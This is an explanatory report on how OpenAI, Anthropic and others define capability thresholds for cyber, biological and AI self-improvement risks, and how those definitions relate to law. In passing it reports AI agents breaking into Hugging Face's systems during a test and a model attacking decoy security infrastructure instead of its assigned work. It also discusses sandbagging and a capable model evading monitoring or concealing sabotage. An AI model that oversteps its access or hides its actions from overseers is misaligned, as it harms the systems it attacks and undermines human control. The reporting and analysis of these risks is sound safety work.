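# Capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks: how they are defined, what they assume and how they relate to legal categories

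## What is a capability threshold, and why do AI developers set them?

A capability threshold describes a level of ability in an AI model at which the developer has promised to add protections or stop work. Developers publish these promises in safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do when they find one. These abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems, could contribute to harm on a very large scale.

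OpenAI's framework has two such levels, High and Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had become its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. This means OpenAI believes that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities at first. On 5 November, OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

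### The terms

Astra is a frontier model, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones in existence. Because the comparison is with current models, a frontier model of 2023 is no longer one. A cruder way to identify frontier models is by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Developers know this figure before testing begins, so they can use it to decide when to test. OpenAI (2023) planned to repeat its tests whenever "effective compute", a measure that also accounts for better algorithms, more than doubled. Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, set a fourfold rise as the trigger for a full assessment. Neither company treated compute as proof that a model had any particular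 capability.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow, and an exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw. If the people who could fix the flaw don't know about it, it is a zero-day vulnerability, so called because they have had zero days to repair it. Modern systems have several layers of defence, and a single flaw often gets an attacker past only one of them. An exploit chain joins several exploits so that each makes the next one possible. A hardened target is a system whose owner follows current good security practice.

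A language model alone only produces text. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts, and the same model can do far more with a good scaffold than with none. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do by improving the scaffold, the instructions or the training. Safeguards are measures to keep a capable model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, limiting who gets access and protecting it from theft.

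### The if-then form

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the basic structure. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

In the essay's example, X is the ability to advise someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The definition must also specify who is being advised, since a model that helps a professor may be useless to a beginner. The essay suggests a person with a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and counts a chance of success above 10% as substantial. Y has two parts. Even determined users must reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and a terrorist group must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that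 make up the model. Refusals alone are not enough, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release the model or keep a copy of it.

When safeguards are required depends on the capability level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. An unreleased model can still do damage if an outsider steals it, an employee misuses it, or it takes harmful actions on its own during training or testing.

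Safeguards take time to build and tests are imprecise, so a developer that waited for certainty would act too late. The Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends a buffer, so that safeguards are due when tests suggest that the capability is near. Anthropic went further in its 2024 policy. If it could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It reached a firm conclusion more than three weeks later.

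### Capability, risk, harm and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries hard to make it do so. Harm is the bad event itself. OpenAI's framework targets severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Risk is how likely such harm is, given the safeguards, the people who have access and the state of the world's defences. Risk can change a great deal while capability stays the same. As the Carnegie Endowment points out, tight control over the materials for a biological weapon could make it infeasible to build even with expert advice, and a model that gave such advice would then pose less risk without being any less capable.

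Refusals also affect a model's risk without lowering its capability level. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's capability tests require a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that refusals do not hide an ability.

OpenAI's first framework conflated capability and risk. It set out four "risk levels", from low to critical, but defined each by what a model could do. OpenAI then scored every model twice, before and after safeguards, and allowed release only if the second score was medium or below. "High" could therefore describe a model with or without its safeguards. The 2025 version replaced the two scores with a single level that describes capability alone, and OpenAI decides separately whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. This is how Astra could be at Critical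 and still, in OpenAI's judgement, be safe enough to release.

Propensity is what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not among those agents. OpenAI later built a simulation in which a model given very hard or impossible tasks could attack decoys in the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned work. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of these tests. Astra never did, although it is better at finding and exploiting security flaws. A more capable model can therefore have a lower propensity to misbehave.

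OpenAI ran this test on its own model in a simulated setting, and a model may act differently where the consequences are real. OpenAI studies this possibility under the name "sandbagging", meaning an ability and propensity to respond to tests in a way that differs from performance under real conditions. Even a perfect result would not have changed Astra's level, because a well-behaved model can still help a malicious user who gets past its refusals, or someone who steals and retrains it. OpenAI counts good behaviour among the safeguards, as part of the case that a capable model won't cause harm by itself.

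### Why thresholds describe abilities and not test scores

OpenAI and Anthropic define a threshold by describing an ability in words, rather than by setting a test score such as 80%. A score would be simpler, but they want to know what would happen if people actually used the model. For biological weapons, the Carnegie Endowment imagines an ideal experiment in which researchers would give determined non-experts a laboratory and the model, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had everything except the model. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's uplift, the extra ability it gives a person.

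Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers approximate it. They can give people harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hard steps, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat and note where people get stuck. They can also put questions to the model, which is quick and cheap and was the most common method when the essay appeared in 2024. These questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them almost certainly can't do the task, but passing is only weak evidence that it can.

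By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests. Anthropic (2026) conceded that it could no longer use these tests to argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't use them to argue strongly that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

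A score also depends on who ran the test and how. The same model may do better with a better scaffold, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Scores can also overstate a model's ability, since it may have seen the answers in its training data. When Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit development, OpenAI worried about this and built a new test from more recent flaws. A threshold tied to the old score would have needed rewriting, but the threshold described an ability, so it could stay the same.

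OpenAI still uses scores by setting "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are levels of performance on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Relying on judgment in this way leaves the thresholds vague. Anthropic's 2024 threshold for weapons depended on whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and two honest experts could disagree about whether the same results met the standard of "significantly". The decision rests with the developer, which has a financial interest in the answer.

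### How frameworks spread, and what developers wanted from them

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, according to Anthropic's remarks for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Anthropic was the first major AI company to act on it. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* dates the first policy to 19 September 2023 and highlights the policy's boldest promise, to pause the scaling of models or delay their release whenever the matching safety procedures were not ready. The company modelled its levels loosely on US government biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. OpenAI followed with a beta version of its framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, signed commitments that the UK and South Korean governments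 announced. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. They could define those thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which a model is used.

OpenAI says it set thresholds to plan ahead. It wrote its framework well before any model had the abilities in question, so that it would know what to do when they emerged. The Carnegie Endowment thinks much of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models next year can sign the same commitment as people who never expect them, because the second group thinks it will require little of them beyond some testing. Anthropic wanted to force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launch and to push rivals into similar policies. It also wanted to use the crossing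 of a threshold as evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act.

Anthropic says the first two hopes came true, at least in part. It built filters against weapons-related content to meet its own standard, and it switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. The third hope largely failed. Models came close to the thresholds without clearly passing them, so Anthropic was itself unsure and could not make a strong case to others. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy to separate the measures it would take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry.

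Voluntary commitments are vulnerable to competition. The Carnegie Endowment favours them but doubts that they will hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and it suggests adding an escape clause to early versions in case a less careful rival pulls ahead. OpenAI has such a clause. It may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, provided that it says so publicly, the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. If-then commitments are also suited only to sudden disasters that can be prevented, and do much less about harm that builds up from many small incidents.

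Governments have since turned part of this practice into law. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to write and publish such frameworks, and in May OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document to show how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI is also revising its original framework, which it said in April 2025 it expected to update before any model reached Critical. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the revision was under way, two weeks before the company placed Astra at Critical. OpenAI has since proposed, in *People must remain in control of the future*, shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive threshold.

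## How does OpenAI define High and Critical capability?

OpenAI's definitions come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company is revising the framework because its models are now approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

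### Which abilities OpenAI tracks

The framework covers only abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack on a hospital group that killed thirty patients would fall far below that threshold. OpenAI has other policies for smaller harms, and it says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

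An ability becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and regular tests, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one realistic scenario reaches the scale above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
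- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the process has begun.

Three areas meet the criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and a single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

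OpenAI removed persuasion from the list because it considers the risks a poor fit for its criteria. The company doesn't say which criterion fails, though it points to its definition of severe harm and argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Persuasion is hard to assess under that definition because propaganda does its damage over months, through many small effects, and nobody can count the result in deaths or dollars with much confidence. OpenAI now deals with persuasion by investigating influence operations and through usage rules that forbid political campaigning and lobbying with its products.

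OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a second list, the "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical level. Basic facts about weapon design are public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, and a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI concluded that it could not fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It also expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than others, which it gives as a reason to prioritise research on them. So a risk can lack thresholds because OpenAI cannot measure it properly, even when the company thinks the possible harm is severe.

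OpenAI split the old autonomy category. It kept self-improvement on the tracked list but made long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) and autonomous replication (surviving, copying itself and gathering resources) Research Categories because their threat models were not mature enough.

### What the two levels mean

OpenAI defines a capability as High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means, and as Critical if it brings a meaningful risk of severe harm by a qualitatively new means, one "with no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, OpenAI expects a High model to lead to many more attacks of the kind that already happen, which could change the balance between attackers and defenders. It fears that a Critical model could let a single actor hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure, by methods nobody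 has prepared for.

The beta framework also had two levels below high and critical, called low and medium. In cybersecurity, a model rated medium made human operators faster at familiar tasks. A model rated high could, without human help, develop proof-of-concept exploits (demonstrations that an attack works) for valuable flaws in hardened targets, or it could carry out an operation after a person had supplied a detailed strategy. OpenAI allowed a model's release only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and its further development only if it scored high or below.

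Version 2 drops the "low" and "medium" levels because, OpenAI says, they played no operational part in its work. Medium had been the highest score at which a model could be released, measured by rerunning the capability tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI now calls that retesting flawed and has stopped doing it, so there is no second score to cap and the lower levels have little use.

OpenAI kept the beta's definition of Critical cyber capability almost unchanged but rewrote the definition of High. The new High threshold is in some respects easier to reach, because it refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, while the beta's referred to hardened ones.

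### The cybersecurity thresholds, phrase by phrase

Each cyber threshold has two conditions, and a model reaches the level by meeting either one. At both levels, one condition concerns finding and exploiting flaws (the exploit route) and the other concerns running a whole attack (the operation route).

The definition of High cyber capability begins with the general statement that the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI doesn't list the bottlenecks, but an obvious one is skilled labour. Someone has to find a way into a system, write the exploit and adapt when it fails, and a small team can do this for only a limited number of targets at once.

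One way a model can reach High is by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". "End-to-end" presumably means everything from first examining a network to achieving the final aim, such as copying a customer database. A "reasonably hardened" target must be somewhere between a neglected network and one with the best current defences, but OpenAI doesn't say where. A company that requires two-step logins but takes six weeks to install security updates might or might not qualify.

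A model can reach High by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model that only discovers flaws does only half of what the phrase describes. "Operationally relevant" presumably excludes flaws that no attacker would bother with, such as one that crashes a program nobody runs. The phrase doesn't require a zero-day or a hardened target, so read literally, it could cover a model that scans the internet for machines with old, publicly known flaws and breaks into them.

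OpenAI introduces both routes with the word "including", so they may be examples of removing a bottleneck and not a complete list. If so, a model could reach High in some third way. It is also unclear whether a model removes a bottleneck if automating an attack with it would cost more than hiring people.

The Critical threshold is more specific. A tool-augmented model (one tested together with software tools) meets its exploit criterion if, without human intervention, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems".

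A "functional" exploit is one that works. Crashing a program is often an early step towards taking control of it, but a model that only causes a crash hasn't built a functional exploit. "All severity levels" refers to the ratings that security teams give to flaws, commonly from low to critical, based on how much damage they allow and how easily an attacker can use them. A "critical" rating is unrelated to OpenAI's Critical level. Minor flaws are plentiful, so the phrase probably means that the model must be able to exploit the most severe flaws too. Read strictly, it could also mean that a model must produce exploits at every rating, which would be an odd thing to test.

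OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many". Three would seem too few and a hundred would surely be enough, but a developer could defend several numbers in between. OpenAI's description of the danger that accompanies this threshold refers to exploits for "all software", which is a much larger claim than "many" systems.

"Real-world" excludes practice targets built for competitions or tests. "Critical systems" is harder to interpret. It might mean only infrastructure whose failure would hurt people directly, such as power grids and hospital networks, or it might also include widely used software on which that infrastructure depends, such as an operating system or a web browser. The broader reading makes the threshold easier to reach and far easier to test, because researchers can have a model attack a browser on their own machines but can't responsibly have it attack a working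 power grid.

A model reaches Critical by the operation route if a person gives it nothing more than a "high level desired goal" and it can plan and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets. Such a goal might be to stop a company from taking payments for a week. The model would choose the target systems, the method and the order of steps. The targets must be better defended than at High, which requires them to be only "reasonably" hardened. OpenAI's two examples of novelty are new zero-days and new methods of command and control, the hidden channel through which an attacker controls machines after breaking in.

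The High and Critical levels are supposed to differ in kind. They arguably do on the operation route, because inventing a new strategy is a different skill from carrying out a familiar one. On the exploit route, the difference looks more like one of degree, because a model that can exploit flaws in four hardened products does the same sort of thing as one that can do so in forty. OpenAI may think that breadth eventually changes the danger, since defenders who can't rely on any of their software are in a new situation, but the text doesn't specify at what point that happens.

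### Four invented models

Applying the text to examples shows which words decide the result. The four models below are imaginary, and each has only the capabilities described.

| Invented model | High | Critical | Likely level | Doubtful point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finds unknown flaws in many programs but cannot exploit them | Exploit route fails on "and exploitation" | No working exploits | Below High | Finding flaws could itself be a "bottleneck", if "including" leaves room for other routes |
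| B finds and exploits zero-days in one hardened web browser, and nowhere else | Exploit route met | One product is not "many" | High | Whether success against one product removes a bottleneck to scaling |
| C runs a whole operation on a weakly defended network | Operation route fails on "reasonably hardened"; exploit route possibly met | Target not hardened | Uncertain | Whether old, known flaws count as "operationally relevant" |
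| D runs whole operations on hardened targets from a single stated goal | Operation route met | Operation route met if the strategy is novel | Critical, or else High | What counts as "novel" |

Model C is the most awkward case. Many organisations have weak defences, and a model that could attack thousands of them at once might do more damage than model B, which threatens a single product until its maker fixes the flaws. Yet the operation route excludes C because its targets are too weakly defended, so C qualifies only under a generous reading of the exploit route.

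Model D's classification depends on what counts as a new strategy. Suppose the model breaks into a well-run bank by combining techniques that criminals have used for years, choosing them cleverly and making no mistakes. An assessor who looks for new techniques would rate it High, but one who thinks a new combination is a new strategy would rate it Critical, which under the framework means halting development.

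### OpenAI's paraphrases

OpenAI has also described both levels in simpler words for the public, and the simpler versions put the lines in different places.

In a December 2025 blog post, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, OpenAI explained that High refers to models that can either develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial sites.

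The part of the blog post's paraphrase about exploits is stricter than the framework, because it requires zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, while the framework requires only that the vulnerabilities be operationally relevant. The part about intrusions is looser, because a model can assist with an operation without automating it from end to end. Model A, which finds flaws but can't exploit them, falls below High under the most natural reading of the framework. It could well be High under the blog post, because it would greatly help a skilled team planning a complex intrusion. Model C moves from High to below High under the blog post if it uses only old flaws and makes no effort to hide, because it then meets neither part.

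OpenAI has publicly described Critical in two ways. On 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, it repeated both routes almost word for word, leaving out only "tool-augmented". On 1 September, when it designated Astra Critical, it used a simpler description, that of a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gave nearly the same description two days later.

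The September wording covers only the exploit route. It omits "all severity levels" and replaces "hardened real-world critical systems" with "well-protected systems", which could describe an ordinary up-to-date laptop. OpenAI may have applied the full text and only simplified the explanation. But a reader comparing the two blog posts would find that High meant zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, and that Critical meant much the same against many such systems with less human guidance. It is hard to tell from this that the two levels are meant to differ in kind, with High covering a familiar danger and Critical an unprecedented one.

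### Biology, chemistry and AI self-improvement

In biology and chemistry, the High and Critical levels differ in who the model helps and what that person can make. A model is High if it gives "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this help against what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Because the comparison year is fixed, a new model can meet the threshold even if the previous year's chatbots were nearly as helpful.

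Critical again has two routes. The first is that the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the top danger class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where agents combine high mortality with easy transmission. The second is that the model, once connected to tools and equipment, can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. Making a known agent this way would also qualify.

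The split between High and Critical is clearer for biological and chemical threats than for cybersecurity. High covers an increase in an existing danger, because more people could make known weapons, while Critical covers a new danger, such as a pathogen that nobody has seen before. But the word "meaningful" is as open to interpretation as anything in the cybersecurity text. OpenAI also prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for the whole category because biological threats can be more severe, so a model's level is weaker evidence of its skill in chemistry.

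For AI self-improvement, High means that the model's effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' situation in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it. The first is an agent that works as a research scientist at a superhuman level. The second is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and OpenAI can sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such an improvement took about twenty weeks in 2024.

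This is the only one of the six thresholds with a numerical rate, but OpenAI labels the speed test a lagging indicator. If the acceleration must last several months before it counts, several generations of models could appear before anyone confirms that the threshold has been reached. At four weeks per generation, three could appear in three months. The leading indicator, a superhuman agent, should give earlier warning, but it has no numerical criterion. Research can also speed up because a company buys more chips or hires more people, so someone has to work out how much of the acceleration the model caused.

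A model can have different capability levels in different areas. In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but found that none reached High in self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

### What each level requires

If a model reaches High capability in any of the three areas, OpenAI must protect it against theft. The practices it will require include strict limits on which employees have access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent security audits. For self-improvement, protection against theft is the only response required at High.

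In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. It can argue that its safeguards suffice because users cannot draw the dangerous ability out of the model, because monitoring will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or because only trustworthy people have access. It can also combine these arguments, so it might accept weaker refusals for a small group of customers whose identity it has verified.

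Cybersecurity is the only category with an additional requirement at High. Before OpenAI uses a model with High cybersecurity capability on a large scale inside the company, it must have safeguards against misalignment, the possibility that the model itself acts against human intentions. This is because a model that is skilled at hacking and can act independently for long periods might get past the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI depends on to control every other risk.

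If a model reaches Critical in any area, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 describes the controls for High in some detail but has no such description for Critical.

Because that promise uses the word "specified", on its own it would allow OpenAI to resume work once it had written the standard down, even without meeting it. The framework's separate requirement for sufficient safeguards during development mostly prevents this, but OpenAI still both writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. In Astra's case, OpenAI paused some of the work, strengthened its protections and then released the model.

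### Are the terms too vague to bind?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on his site AI Lab Watch, thought version 2 was an improvement. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he credited OpenAI with thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together and with taking seriously the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But in the post's subtitle he called the framework "underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". He concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance. He was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber.

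His point about assurance is separate from the problem of vague thresholds, and it may matter more. If everyone agreed that a model had High capability, OpenAI would still need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework gives no figure, so that could mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. But OpenAI supplied only a list of arguments it might make and examples of tests that could support them, with a warning not to treat the examples as a definitive checklist.

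Outsiders would find it hard to hold OpenAI to its commitment on Critical models. OpenAI leaves "many" and "sufficiently" undefined and has the final say on what they mean, so a critic who accused it of ignoring a Critical model would have to dispute those definitions. The company's leadership can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse them.

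OpenAI argues that assigning a capability level requires judgement because tests can be faulty. It bases the level on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. A fixed rule would force it to accept a result from a test it knew was faulty, whether the fault made the model look weak or strong. In November 2026 OpenAI extended the argument to industry-wide standards. It said these would have to suit different technical approaches, and that interpreting them would "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

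Astra gives this some support. In August, OpenAI used expert assessments as well as its own tests to conclude that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it accepted delays to an important product as a result. It could have exploited the vague wording by pointing out that nobody had defined "many" and carried on. But this is one decision, made under heavy public scrutiny a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the same wording would have permitted the opposite conclusion.

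The argument for judgement also doesn't justify leaving the threshold's terms undefined. Experts may well need freedom to decide how much a test result proves, but they would still have it if OpenAI named the kinds of system that count as critical, described the defences that make a target hardened and said roughly how many is "many". Precise terms would have drawbacks, since a definition written in 2025 might fit the attacks of 2027 badly, and a developer could build a model that stopped just short of the threshold. OpenAI accepted those drawbacks for self-improvement when it included the figure of one fifth of the time in that threshold.

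## How do other developers draw the same lines?

Most large AI developers have thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, with wording similar to OpenAI's. They disagree much more about cybersecurity, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Developers also make different promises about what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, so two companies can agree about what a model can do and still treat it differently.

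### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains four thresholds. Two of them, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its model reports, cover chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers weapons that are not novel. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy it. OpenAI's High level covers nearly the same people but refers only to creating the threat. A model that could help a novice produce dangerous bacteria but not deploy them might therefore reach High but not CB-1.

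CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates from leading universities. To design and use such a weapon, the team would ordinarily have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for that specialist. Anthropic compares this with what the team could do using only the best AI models of 2023.

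This wording dates from May 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team with a weapon threatening damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic has since lowered the damage required and raised the level of help. A model that saved such a team six months of work on a pathogen as deadly as COVID-19 would not have met the old threshold, because the weapon was too weak, and would not meet the new one if the team still needed its specialist.

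Another threshold concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and it depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. An AI system meets it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can act alone and conceal its actions well enough to plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The same model could meet this threshold inside Anthropic, where it helps to train and test its successors, but not at a customer that uses it to answer emails.

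The last threshold covers automated research in any field where fast progress could upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and the automation of research is a likely reason.

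"Dramatic" means a doubling of the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a combined gain of 9×. At double the rate, it would make two years' progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81×. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. Making researchers twice as productive would probably not be enough.

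Version 3.0 could be read as referring to either progress itself or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. But version 3.1 compared the rate of progress only with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. If progress would otherwise have slowed by half, AI tools would have doubled the rate just by keeping it steady. Version 3.4 excludes that case by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.

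Anthropic's threshold requires a smaller acceleration than the fivefold one in OpenAI's Critical threshold, and Anthropic will act on an expected acceleration as well as an observed one. It relied on an expected acceleration on 10 November, when it told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold, unlike most capability thresholds, can describe the progress of a whole company rather than a single model.

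Anthropic used to have a threshold in this area that was easier to reach, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it but conceded that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, and the April text no longer has a threshold for entry-level research. Anthropic acknowledges in the April and July texts that earlier or more measurable thresholds might be sensible.

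### Cybersecurity and Claude Mythos Preview

None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers hacking. In its October 2024 policy, the company wrote that cyber operations "require significant investigation", as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted, but it has not set a threshold for them. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophe" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, while most cyberattacks do damage that people can eventually repair.

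In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive use, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and has since extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, then in force, had no cyber threshold that could have required these restrictions, and Anthropic stated in the model's system card that the policy was not the reason for them.

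So Anthropic's most prominent restriction on a model came from a decision made outside its capability thresholds. This is some evidence that a developer can respond to a danger it hasn't written down, and Anthropic may have moved faster because it didn't need to settle whether Mythos Preview had crossed a threshold. But nobody outside the company could have predicted the decision from its policy, and the policy wouldn't require Anthropic to decide the same way again. OpenAI's cyber thresholds are vague, but critics can at least hold the company to what they say.

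Cyber abilities can still matter indirectly under Anthropic's policy. A model that is good at hacking may also be good at evading Anthropic's internal monitoring, which is relevant to the threshold for misaligned systems. Anthropic must also explain in its regular Risk Reports how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, and it may assess risks beyond the four.

### What Anthropic no longer promises

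*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included Anthropic's original promise to hold models back until its safeguards were ready, regardless of what other companies did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to by itself. For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections against weapons misuse to more kinds of use, and to share policy recommendations for detecting the most likely threats. For the industry, it recommends stricter protections that would make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to steal the model or reliably get past its refusals. This would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

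It gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. A single company may also be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that the fifth security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

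Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve what it calls a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
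- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

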